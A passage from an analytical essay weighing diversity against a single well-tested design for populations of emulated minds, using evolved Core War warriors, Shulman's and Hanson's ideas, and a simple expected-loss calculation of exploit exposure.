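An average evolved warrior beat or tied with 28% of the human-written ones. As a rough analogy, if an exploit developed for one mind also worked on 28% of other variants, its expected reach in a population split equally among ten variants would be about 35%. But the evolved warriors as a group beat or tied with 96% of the opponents. Variety limited what a single attacker could do, but most targets were still vulnerable to an adversary willing to develop a new attack for each.

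In the second experiment, each new warrior also had to face the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors gradually became better at handling human-written opponents they had not evolved against. Their behaviour also became more similar from one run to another, although their source code remained just as varied. This convergence was weak and visible only when the researchers combined many runs, but it shows that warriors with different code can behave alike and, by extension, share weaknesses.

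The experiment also weakens the case for variety, because it shows that training against past opponents can make a single design more robust. One evolved warrior beat or tied with about 85% of the human-written ones. Rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, fell by 77% when each new warrior faced ten past winners instead of one. The fluctuating mode of the Red Queen depends on similar reversals, in which no type does best against every opponent. Developers who record past attacks can train a mind against all of them, making those attacks less likely to work again.

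However, past winners did not change in response to new warriors, and the human-written opponents had not been designed to beat those new warriors. The results therefore show robustness against a range of existing threats, but not against an adversary who studies the latest design and needs to find only one kind of attack that still works.

### One well-tested design or several

A strong reply to the case for variety is that defenders can concentrate on one design. Shulman proposed testing copies of a saved mind exhaustively, in staged situations and by observing its software directly. The results would apply to every fresh copy. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about a human population of clones, describes a similar advantage. A clan prone to coeliac disease would know this from experience and could avoid gluten. The essay suggests that a clan could run 10 to 100 times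 as many experiments of equal quality as an organisation studying the same number of unrelated people. But many of the lessons would apply only to that clan.

Dividing the same effort among several designs could leave each one weaker. Suppose every design starts with 16 serious flaws and each month of testing finds half of those that remain. Four months of testing would leave one flaw in a single design, but dividing those months equally among four designs would leave eight in each. If the designs shared all their flaws, testing one would help the others too, but an exploit for one would work on all of them. Variety therefore requires the most extra testing when it offers the most protection.

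Developers can also repair every copy at once, as software companies do. The selfing nematodes that died out under attack from coevolving bacteria had no such remedy. According to Hanson, ems could afford to save archive copies at least every five minutes of their own experience, so a clan could survive the loss of all its running copies. But the archived copies would have the same weakness until someone found and fixed it. An adversary could also search a stolen copy for weaknesses unobserved, which gives Hanson's ems another reason to fear theft.

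Whether variety is worth its cost depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Let q be the probability that an adversary finds one exploit in a given year, and let d be the share of a year's output that each affected instance loses. Compared with a single design, k equal variants save an average of

qd(1 − 1/k)(1 − τ)

If q is 0.2, d is 0.5 and τ is 0.6, ten variants save 3.6% of output. They are worth having only if building, testing and running them takes up less than that. If τ were zero, the limit would be 9%.

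This calculation assumes that adversaries find the same number of exploits however many variants there are. If every variant gives them another chance, variety can increase the average loss. Suppose each variant has an independent 1% chance per year of yielding an exploit. A single design then exposes an average of 1% of instances each year. Ten variants yield an average of 0.1 exploits a year, and each exploit reaches 64% of instances when τ is 0.6. The average exposure is then about 6.4% of instances each year. Variety reduces the average loss only if adversaries have limited time or money, or if they find it unprofitable to attack the smaller variants.

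Competition might also eliminate useful variety. Shulman expected wages in an unregulated market for emulations to fall until they barely covered the cost of running them. A lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for computers. A variant that was 5% less productive could disappear even if it protected the population against rare attacks, because the owners of the other variants would benefit from that protection without paying for it.

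Average losses matter less where a simultaneous failure would be irreversible, as it might be if copies of one mind made up an entire army or police force. Even expensive variety could be worthwhile there. Shulman proposed something similar for enforcing a treaty between rival states. Each inspection team would contain copies from every lineage in the coalition, and each member would have its own way of raising the alarm. He intended this to stop one side from cheating, but it could also help if an adversary corrupted one lineage, provided the same attack did not work on the others.
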